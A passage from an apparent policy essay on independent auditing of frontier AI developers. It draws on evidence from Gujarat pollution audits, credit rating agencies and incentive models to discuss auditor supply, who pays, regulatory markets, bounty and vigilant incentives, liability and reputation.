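New mandates can quickly make the shortage of auditors much worse. The White House accord's deadline is the end of this month, and Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. Developers may then compete for whichever auditors are available, and officials may approve weak firms to avoid admitting that the law can't work. Exempting developers that can't find a qualified auditor avoids these problems, but it gives them a reason not to look very hard.

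Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a reserve of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly. Brundage and colleagues would train academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside grants for new firms. All of these would help, but training auditors takes time, and audits can become mandatory with only a few months' notice.

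The quickest remedy is to stagger the deadlines. If an audit takes four months, six developers with the same deadline need six teams, but with staggered deadlines two teams can audit all six over a year, starting with the developers whose systems look most dangerous.

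## Who pays, and what experiments show about it

In most industries, the audited company pays its auditor directly, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. The company that creates the risk then bears the cost, and nobody has to set up a fund or pass a tax. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers' fees and philanthropy currently fund AI assessment. They would prefer to see AI assessment move away from the auditee-pays model before the field grows much further.

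### Why a flat fee is not enough

Even with a flat fee, an auditor may worry about losing future work. Suppose an annual audit pays $1 million whatever it finds, of which $200,000 is profit. The auditor expects a satisfied client to stay for five more years, and thinks a client that receives a damning report is 50% likely to dismiss it immediately. Reporting the problem would then cost the auditor an expected 0.5 × 5 × $200,000 = $500,000 in future profit, or half of one year's fee.

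In general, let g be the yearly profit from a client, n the number of further years the auditor expects to keep it, and d the amount by which a bad report raises the chance of dismissal. The expected cost of reporting a problem is then

d × n × g

If the client doesn't control the contract, d is zero. A fixed term during which the client can't dismiss the auditor also makes d zero, at least until the term is nearly over. A rule that an auditor serves only once makes n zero. But none of these measures stops an auditor from going easy on one client to attract others.

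Bias can also arise without any calculation about future work. In one experiment, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and misled them about which side had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

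It matters whether this kind of loyalty comes from being paid or from being chosen. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, tested the two separately. Participants played auditors and suppliers, and the auditors saw imperfect evidence of how responsibly a supplier behaved. Some suppliers both chose and paid their auditor, while others only paid. To make the source of the money obvious, suppliers had to click a button to pay while the auditor waited (see the online appendix).

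Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence looked bad, but not when the supplier had only paid them. The chosen auditors were no more likely to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they were probably returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves. In DeAngelo's terms, being chosen lowered P(report | found) but did not change P(find).

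Evidence from real audits is less reassuring about payment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015), the analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits mentioned earlier, found that auditors reported fewer violations when the audited supplier paid, possibly because suppliers who pay often have a say in choosing the auditor. Suppliers who pay may also differ from the rest in other ways, and a study of past audits, unlike an experiment, can't rule out the effect of those differences.

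### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

This system's rules included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest ones. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Auditors can't have been taking all the measurements at that price, because a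 proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative. In two industrial regions, 473 plants needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the existing one.

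The new system changed four things. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were the backchecks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

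gap = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

and averaged the gaps into one score for each auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the researchers found 59% over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings, so auditors were apparently writing down numbers that would pass without looking too good.

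The table gives the main results for all pollutants together.

| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a reading was within the limit | 29% of readings | Down 23 percentage points, or about 80% |
| Extra reports just below the limit, compared with backchecks | 27% of readings | Down 19 percentage points, or 69% |
| Auditors' readings compared with backchecks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.21 standard deviations higher |
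| Actual pollution, about six months after the last audits | | Down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Actual readings within the limit at that time | 57% | Up 2.7 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Differences in auditors' skill can't easily explain the improvement. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. They evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did one when they had a financial reason to. This is evidence that accreditation alone won't produce good audits, because the firms filing false reports were certified.

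The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also contribute a lot to the average fall. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

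Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because a plant could halve its pollution and still be far over the limit. The worst polluters also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them, and an AI developer that faces no consequences would have little reason to respond to an audit.

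*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's companion report for a research funder, describes a parallel experiment that more than doubled the number of government inspections. The regulator issued more citations and warnings, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. These preliminary results suggest that fixing the audits did at least as much good as adding inspections.

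The new audits cost more because auditors now had to do the work. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Which part did the work

The experiment compared a package of four changes with the old system, so it can't show how much each change contributed. To test every combination, the researchers would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants each, which is too few plants per group to give meaningful estimates.

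Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If a plant could still choose its auditor, paying auditors from a central pool would not stop it from picking a lenient one. Backchecks would achieve little while a reputation for leniency still attracted clients. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the plant. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

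Because the accuracy bonus was added only in the second year, its effect can be partly separated from that of the other changes. At plants in the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell during 2009, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. Reports from the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year, and that paying for accuracy made them more honest.

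That comparison is weaker than the main experiment because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time. At the new year, the researchers also drew a new set of auditors and showed auditors how the formula would have scored their 2009 readings. Learning that someone was comparing the numbers might have made auditors more careful even without a bonus. The new system also produced higher readings in its first year, so the other three changes had some effect without the bonus.

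Vannutelli studied Italian towns that kept paying their auditors after a random draw replaced the mayor's choice, and found that the towns' finances improved. Pensamiento and Valdés found that auditors were no more lenient when they were paid by a supplier that had not chosen them. Neither setting closely resembles an AI audit, but both studies suggest that letting developers choose their auditors does more harm than having developers pay them.

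### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to default, do a similar job to auditors. They used to charge investors but switched to charging the companies that issue bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies were rating the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

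*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change.

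S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The rise occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) identify by their higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. When they were more optimistic about a company than investor-paid agencies were, the company tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more confidential information.

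Both studies could be right about what they measured, since payment by the issuer may make an auditor more likely to find a problem but less likely to report one it has found. The earlier auditor, with an audit quality of 0.54, finds 60% of serious problems. If a paying client cooperated so well that the auditor found 80%, quality would improve as long as the auditor still reported more than 67.5% of its findings. This is the best argument for letting AI developers pay their auditors. But a law or contract can require a developer to open its files whoever pays, so an auditor can get that access without the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the developer.

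Besides changing who pays, another remedy is to make assessors justify their judgments. *Evaluating Proposed Remedies for Credit Rating Agency Failures* (Jollineau, Tanlu and Winn, 2014) tested both remedies with MBA students acting as rating analysts. Ratings were highest when the borrower paid and the students didn't have to explain themselves. Ratings fell when someone else paid, and also when the students had to justify any departure from a quantitative model, but combining the two lowered them no further. Requiring written reasons is much cheaper than creating a new funding system. However, students in a laboratory don't have a real client to lose, and a lower rating isn't always more accurate.

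Payment by investors also biases ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, again with business students. The students gave a company higher ratings when their agency's important client would gain from a rise in the company's value, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias shrank when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice it.

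Something similar may have been possible at Egan-Jones, a real agency that charges investors. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned it for falsely stating that it didn't know whether its clients had bet for or against particular securities. Its staff knew some clients' positions, and on at least three occasions someone passed this information to the founder, who was also the main analyst.

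### From factories to AI developers

Gujarat's reform worked partly because pollution is easy to check. An engineer can return to the same chimney a few days later, take the same reading and compare it with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In AI, repeating a standard test on a saved copy of a model can be almost as simple. But rechecking whether a company's safeguards are adequate, or whether its staff follow procedures under pressure, means repeating much of the audit, and there is no agreed limit to compare the result with.

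This matters most for accuracy pay. In Gujarat, the backcheck was a good approximation of the truth. If an AI auditor earned more for agreeing with a second auditor, it would have a reason to guess the other's findings and leave out anything unusual. It would also earn the full bonus when both missed the same problem. Paying for accuracy seems feasible for a few repeatable tests and risky for the rest of the audit.

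Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and still find competent ones. They could also distinguish the new system's effect from chance. If the same experiment were run on the six companies in the White House accord, with three in each group, the best possible result would be three honest audits under the new system and three false ones in the other group. Even if the system made no difference, random assignment would produce that split one time in 20, so the result would be only moderately convincing, and a real one would be messier.

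The problem is probably milder in AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented test results, but there is no evidence that METR or Apollo does, so a new payment system would have less to fix. In their companion report, Duflo and colleagues speculate that the reform would matter less for the state's largest plants. Those plants' auditors are big, mostly non-profit institutions that may care more about their reputation, though the team had no data on them. Several AI evaluators are also non-profits with reputations to protect.

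That is some reassurance, but it doesn't justify leaving the incentives alone. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation did not reliably keep reporting honest even in very concentrated American markets. A subtle bias in AI audits would also be harder to detect than the bias in Gujarat, where thousands of readings clustered just below a known limit.

The general lesson for AI is that competent auditors can report very differently when a client can no longer hire, pay or dismiss them. The size of the effect does not carry over, so a central fund can't be expected to remove 80% of false reports in AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that the details would have to fit each market. For example, they suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

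### Other people who could pay

Every alternative payer has interests of its own. The table lists who would ultimately bear the cost and the main new bias to expect.

| Payer | Who bears the cost | New bias |
|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | Developers, and partly their customers through higher prices | Leniency towards risky practices that all developers share |
| Fund run by a regulator | Developers or taxpayers, depending on who fills the fund | Reluctance to find fault with products the regulator has already allowed |
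| Insurers | Developers, through premiums | Neglect of uninsured harm; exaggeration of risks that justify a higher premium |
| Business customers | The customers | Findings that suit the customer's commercial position |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Attention to the risks donors care about; dramatic findings that attract money |
| Government budget | Taxpayers | Leniency towards favoured national companies, or harshness towards political opponents |

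An industry levy is the most direct replacement for fees from audited companies, because the same companies pay but none pays its own auditor. In a July 2025 Tech Policy Press proposal, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggest that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would help start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it. The fund would both select and pay the assessors.

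The levy rate is the size of the pool divided by the contributors' combined spending or revenue. To raise $100 million a year at 0.05%, the fund would need contributors with combined capital spending of $200 billion. Koivula and Tlaie put top companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. The rate would have to be 0.088% if six companies all spent the lower amount, or 0.017% if they all spent the higher amount. The spending figures are for 2025 and appear to include spending on things other than AI.

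A levy on revenue works the same way. To raise a $100 million pool, the rate would be 1% if the contributors' combined revenue were $10 billion, and 0.1% if it were $100 billion.

Dividing the pool equally among six developers would provide almost $17 million for each. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would easily pay for an AAL-2 audit and probably an AAL-3 audit. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people to do the audits.

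Choosing the base for a levy is harder than setting its rate. A levy on capital spending would collect little from a developer that rents its computing power, and a levy on revenue would collect nothing from a company that has built a dangerous model but has no sales yet. A fund could calculate both amounts and charge each company the higher one.

Contributions also need to be compulsory. If they are voluntary and one company provides 40% of the money, the fund will be reluctant to upset it, and auditors will again depend, indirectly, on a company they audit. Even with a compulsory levy, developers share an interest in cheap, undemanding audits, so they should not control the fund's board. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how serious this problem would be, because the researchers raised the money for its central pool themselves and nobody with a stake in the results was paying.

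A regulator could run the fund instead, and a little evidence suggests this helps. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors, in which independence improved when a regulator appointed the auditor. The experiment relied on questionnaire responses rather than real audits, and it did not test who pays. However, a regulator that has approved a model may be embarrassed when an auditor finds a serious flaw in it. To guard against this, the fund could have its own budget and be kept separate from the officials who make decisions about particular models.

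Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But an insurer benefits most from an accurate audit before it sets the premium. After an accident, it would gain from a report that the developer had broken the terms of its policy. An auditor that depended on the insurer for work would know this, much as the students in the rating experiment knew what their client wanted.

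Relying on business customers to pay for audits creates a different problem, because each would prefer to read a report that somebody else had bought. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 customers. It would be worth $5 million to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. The law professor John Coffee made the same point about credit ratings in *Ratings Reform*, arguing that a system in which users pay was unlikely to develop without help from regulators because ratings are a public good. A large customer that did pay for an audit might also want it to be reassuring, if the customer had already built its products on the model, or to find some faults, if it was negotiating a discount.

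Philanthropy avoids all commercial clients and can raise large sums for at least one evaluator, since METR has received $71 million. But a charity that depends on donors' concern about AI has some reason to keep them concerned, and an audit that finds nothing wrong does little to help it raise money. Donors can also change their minds, which is a problem for an auditor with a commitment of several years. Multi-year grants from several unconnected donors would help with both problems.

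Government money is steadier in some countries. The UK AI Security Institute reports £66 million in annual funding, roughly the same order of magnitude as the $100 million pool. Public funding also makes sense in principle, because people who never use AI would benefit from avoiding a disaster. But taxpayers would cover a cost that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford, and a new government can cut the budget.

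Coffee considered a hybrid for complex securities in which the investor would choose the rating agency and the issuer would pay. In an AI version, an outside body would choose the auditor, set the fee and bill the developer. Britain's financial regulator can use skilled persons in a similar way, and the arrangement fits the evidence that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. It also needs no central fund, so a country could adopt it sooner than a levy. The outside body would have to set the fee high enough for a proper audit, and the developer must not be able to delay payment when it dislikes the findings.

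Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any one model. In January 2026 they wrote that evidence on the alternatives was limited, and called for urgent research and for progress by the end of the year. METR's fundraising is some progress, although METR did not take developers' fees before. The White House accord moves in the opposite direction, since its six companies are due to hire their own auditors by the end of the year.

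## Incentives for careful auditing

Making auditors independent of developers removes a reason to be lenient, but it doesn't give them an incentive to be thorough. More tests, more interviews and a second reading of the logs cost money, and outsiders rarely see whether an auditor has done this extra work.

### When careful work pays

Let c be the extra cost of a careful audit compared with a quick one. Let p be the chance that the developer has a serious problem, and d the amount by which careful work raises the chance of finding it. The extra effort then has a p × d chance of turning up a problem that a quick audit would miss. If it does, the auditor reports the problem and loses business worth L. If the auditor does a quick audit instead and misses the problem, there is a chance q that someone later exposes the miss. The auditor then suffers a penalty D, which includes fines, damages and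 lost clients. Careful work pays if

p · d · (q · D − L) > c

For example, let p be 0.2, d 0.5 and q 0.3, with a penalty of $50 million, lost business of $10 million and an extra cost of $1 million. Finding and reporting the problem saves the auditor an expected penalty of $15 million but costs it $10 million in business, a net saving of $5 million. The extra work has a 10% chance of producing that saving, so it is worth $0.5 million, which is less than its $1 million cost. If reporting cost the auditor no business, the extra work would be worth $1.5 million, and the auditor would gain by doing it.

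With L still at $10 million, careful auditing would also become the more profitable choice if the chance of exposure rose above 40% or the penalty rose above about $67 million.

The condition assumes that the auditor reports whatever it finds. That is plausible with these numbers, because hiding a problem would save $10 million of business but carry an expected penalty of $15 million. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, the expected penalty would fall to $5 million. The auditor would then be better off not knowing about the problem, so it would avoid careful work even if the work were free.

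The condition also assumes that the penalty for a miss is the same however careful the auditor was, that the auditor cares only about average profit, and that it can afford the penalty, which small evaluators can't. In the previous section's example of a $1 million audit, reporting a problem cost the auditor an expected $500,000 in future profit. If careful work adds $200,000 to the cost of that audit and the auditor has only $5 million to lose, the extra work is worth $100,000 to the auditor, less than it costs. Raising the fine to $500 million would change nothing, because the auditor would go bankrupt after losing its $5 million.

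Many auditors, clearly including some of today's evaluators, are careful because they want to know the answer. The condition describes an auditor that responds only to money. It is safer to design rules for such an auditor, especially once mandatory audits attract firms with no particular interest in AI safety.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI developers to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, and relies on competition among those regulators to improve the oversight. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Hadfield and Clark, who first circulated the idea in 2019, argue that governments can't write technical rules quickly enough for AI. Industry standards bodies can, they say, but shouldn't decide questions of public values because voters can't hold them to account.

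Under their plan, the government sets outcomes and private regulators work out how to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. The regulators can write rules, impose fines or build software that monitors a developer's systems, so they have more power than an auditor. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. Since all licensed regulators have to achieve the government's outcomes, they should compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

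Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose work justifies high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks can't make a model significantly more useful to terrorists seeking biological toxins. The panel would decide what counts as "high confidence", review the companies often at first, and add more specific requirements as it learned more.

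Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might compete for clients by asking less of them, or "skimp on performance to win the business of targets". They want governments to check the regulators' results and suspend or revoke the licences of those that do this. They think this could be easier than regulating AI companies directly, because a government might have five or ten regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies. The regulators would also have a reason to expose cheating by their competitors.

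This answer is convincing when the government can measure the outcome. It could count the accidents involving the self-driving cars each regulator oversees, and a lenient regulator would soon stand out. But in most years there will probably be no biological attacks to count, whether the red-teamers are good or bad. The panel would have to judge their methods instead, and a company could cut costs on anything the panel didn't examine.

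Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, because regulators that can't lose clients have little reason to improve. But easy switching also raises L, the business a regulator loses by reporting bad news. A reasonable compromise would let developers switch only at fixed intervals, and never while they are disputing a finding.

The market may also be too small for regulators to compete. Hadfield and Clark say that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some. Frontier AI has a few more companies than that, but probably not enough to support five or ten regulators.

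Their two cautionary examples fit the condition above. Before the 2008 crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their errors, so D was low. Government oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes was badly underfunded, so q was low. Regulatory markets would fail in the same way if a government licensed private regulators and then didn't pay for anyone to check on them.

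### Paying auditors to catch developers

The condition treats p as fixed, but a developer might behave better because it knows its auditor is good. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this effect and finds that it can undermine one of the most natural ways to reward auditors, a bounty for each unsafe company they catch.

The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that pays the auditors but can't tell which ones are high-quality. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company but loses 1 unit of money without government support. A low-quality auditor breaks even but never catches an unsafe company.

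The companies see what kind of auditor they have and then race each other to develop a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work goes faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If an auditor catches the company, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. Companies have three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they have a high-quality auditor.

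Each company fears losing the race. With the paper's numbers and low-quality auditors, two safe companies expect to earn 49 units each, and two unsafe ones only 30 each. But a safe company racing an unsafe one loses both the prize and what it spent on safety, for a payoff of −1, so companies tend to become unsafe. A high-quality auditor raises that payoff to 39, because it often catches the unsafe rival and slows it down. Being safe is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

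High-quality auditors would therefore make everyone safer, provided that careful auditing is profitable for them. The government could pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for catching unsafe companies, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive. Or it could pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed (a vigilant incentive). The table shows what each type of auditor earns, calculated from the paper's formulas.

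| Companies' strategy | Bounty: high-quality auditor | Bounty: low-quality auditor | Vigilant: high-quality auditor | Vigilant: low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. When companies adapt to their auditor, a high-quality auditor never meets an unsafe company, so it never earns a bounty and loses its whole investment. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor still finds no unsafe companies. Auditors learn to stop investing, and companies become unsafe again.

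Under the vigilant incentive, a high-quality auditor keeps its payment because its clients are behaving well, while a low-quality one loses it because its clients are not. For this to work, the payment g only has to exceed the extra cost of being good, with a small adjustment if low-quality auditors catch some unsafe companies:

g > (profit of a low-quality auditor − profit of a high-quality auditor) / (1 − x²)

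where x is the low-quality auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. In the main example x is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Bova and colleagues then simulated what happens when auditors and companies copy their more successful peers. In the situations where society needed high-quality auditors, none stayed high-quality with bounties, while many, but not all, did with vigilant incentives. Some didn't because, if companies become safe out of habit, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Auditors then get lazy until some companies notice and start taking risks again.

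Combining the two schemes doesn't work well either. The benefit disappeared when bounties made up 20% of the incentive, though a 10% share did little harm. Paying auditors too much can also backfire. If a technology's risks are low, society may prefer companies to move fast, and well-paid auditors will slow them down anyway.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important simplification is that the government always discovers what a low-quality auditor missed. In practice, it would discover only some of it. Suppose the government discovers a missed problem with probability q, and companies adapt to their auditor. A low-quality auditor then keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and being high-quality is more profitable only if q × g is greater than 1. At q = 0.3, as in the earlier example, g would have to be about 3.3 units, almost three times the payment in the model. The effectiveness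 of vigilant incentives is therefore limited by the quality of the government's own monitoring, which Bova and colleagues call essential.

The model also makes bounties look worse than they are, because its companies are perfectly safe whenever they try to be. Real developers make mistakes, so a good auditor would still find some problems to be paid for. But the model leaves out a danger of bounties that Bova and colleagues discuss separately, that auditors might exaggerate problems or make them up. They don't object to ordinary bug bounties, where a company rewards people for finding flaws in its own software, because the company generally isn't punished for those flaws.

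In the model, companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors don't compete for clients or collude with them. The model also doesn't examine whether auditors would agree to take part, and few firms would want a business in which one missed problem could cost them the year's income. With about 10 AI companies instead of 50, which would be closer to the situation in frontier AI, the companies behaved more erratically and the incentives reduced risk less.

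The warning about bounties seems more reliable than the exact size of the payments, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the model. An auditor who deters bad behaviour has less of it to catch, so paying auditors only for what they catch underpays the best ones.

A practical version of the vigilant incentive would be to hold back part of each auditor's fee for a few years and release it if no missed problem comes to light. This would also work for small evaluators that can't afford large penalties, since they would forfeit money they hadn't yet received. The drawback is that small evaluators often need the cash sooner.

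### Liability and safe harbours for auditors

People harmed by an AI system might sue the auditor that gave it a clean report, which raises D and encourages auditors to be careful. A developer might also sue over an unfavourable report that drove away customers or cut its share price, which raises L and encourages auditors to stay silent. Ideally, the law should protect auditors from lawsuits by developers over unfavourable reports while still allowing people who were harmed to sue.

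Brundage and colleagues worry that an AI auditor has far less money than the developers it examines, and that one accident could cost it much more than it ever earned in fees. An auditor might therefore sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which are the ones that most need an audit.

Bova and colleagues point out that a much smaller penalty can change the behaviour of auditors than of developers, because auditors don't share in the huge profits from being first with a new technology. In their model, a large enough penalty almost eliminated low-quality auditing except where the risks were very low. But they add that good auditors must be unlikely to pay the penalty, or nobody will want the job.

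One way to do this is to penalise only careless auditors. In the first example, every auditor that missed a problem faced the same penalty. Suppose instead that a careful auditor pays no penalty, and that a quick audit finds 30% of problems. Being careful then saves the auditor an expected 0.2 × 0.7 × $15 million = $2.1 million in penalties and loses it $1 million in business. The gain of $1.1 million is slightly more than the extra $1 million that a careful audit costs, so being careful is now profitable even though the penalty hasn't increased. This works only if a court can tell a careful audit from a careless one years later, which is another reason for auditors to keep detailed records.

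A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose one for auditors and safety researchers who test in good faith, follow established best practices, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse confidential information. If challenged, auditors would have to show that they had met these conditions. The safe harbour would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of people doing legitimate tests.

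This last protection matters most to researchers who work without a contract. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. Developers can fix this without a new law by publishing rules for permitted testing and promising not to retaliate against anyone who follows them, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

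A safe harbour protects auditors from liability if they follow best practices. Its main risk is that an injured person could sue neither the developer nor the auditor, so a law that creates one should leave the developer fully liable for the same harm.

### Reputation

Losing its reputation can harm an auditor more than any fine. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost nearly all its clients before the court case against it ended. But the threat of a damaged reputation, like the threat of a fine, encourages careful auditing only if the problems auditors miss later come to light, and few of the problems missed in AI audits do.

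The other difficulty is that customers and the public want an auditor to be strict, but the developers that hire it may prefer it to be lenient. An auditor known among developers for quick work and few awkward questions could attract plenty of business for years.

Buyers who can't judge quality may also drive good auditors out of the market, as the economist George Akerlof argued for used cars in 1970. Suppose a careful audit costs $2 million to carry out and is worth $3 million to a buyer, while a careless one costs $1 million and is worth $0.5 million. If half the auditors are careful and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay at most the average value of $1.75 million. Careful auditors can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only careless audits are on offer, they won't pay even $1 million for one unless the law requires an audit, in which case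 the careless auditors get all the business.

Trusted marks solve this problem for some products. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* gives the example of the UL mark, which shows that an independent laboratory has tested a toaster, and says AI systems lack such a signal. Fathom has hoped to become an official certifier of AI, so it has an interest in this argument. Fathom is right that buyers need a signal, but a mark is only as good as the tests behind it. A laboratory can test a toaster in a few days, and if the tests are poor, faulty toasters cause enough fires for someone to notice. People would have to decide whether to trust a mark for frontier AI without that kind of feedback.

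Public ratings of auditors could encourage careful auditing, as long as they don't simply reward auditors for finding problems. Bova and colleagues warn that ratings of that kind would act like a bounty, since an auditor whose clients behaved well would get a poor score. They would prefer ratings that reward truthfulness. Truthfulness is harder to measure, but a rating could at least record whether an auditor's methods were sound and whether later events contradicted its reports.

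### Who would want a careful auditor

A developer that is confident in its systems has a reason to choose a strict auditor, because a clean report from a strict auditor reassures customers more. This incentive exists only if customers know which auditors are strict. Otherwise, even an honest developer might as well choose a cheaper auditor.

The number of companies that take part also matters. If only careful developers pay for audits, they have higher costs while their rivals make the same safety claims for free. Brundage and colleagues fear that if participation is selective, responsible developers would be at a disadvantage and the public would be exposed to the worst ones.

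Insurers can reward a developer for a good audit with a lower premium. An audit that lowers the estimated chance of a $100 million claim from 3% to 1% should reduce the yearly premium by about $2 million. That is more than the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimate as the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. The same audit could help the many businesses that build products on the developer's model get insurance.

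Insurers can only play this part if they know what they are covering. Many existing policies don't say clearly whether they cover harm from AI, and insurers often need government approval before they can exclude it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. If a policy covers AI, the insurer has a reason to investigate the risk, and if it doesn't, businesses have a reason to buy separate cover. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for accidents in everyday use than for the deeper uncertainties of developing frontier models.

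Governments could demand audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health care and defence. Brundage and colleagues see this as a middle way between a law for the whole industry and doing nothing. The government would specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the auditor's accreditation, and could require the developer to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Contracts need this detail because a developer asked only for "an independent audit" has reason to buy the cheapest one available. This approach wouldn't reach developers that don't sell to governments, and a ministry that badly wants a particular model may be tempted to waive the rule.

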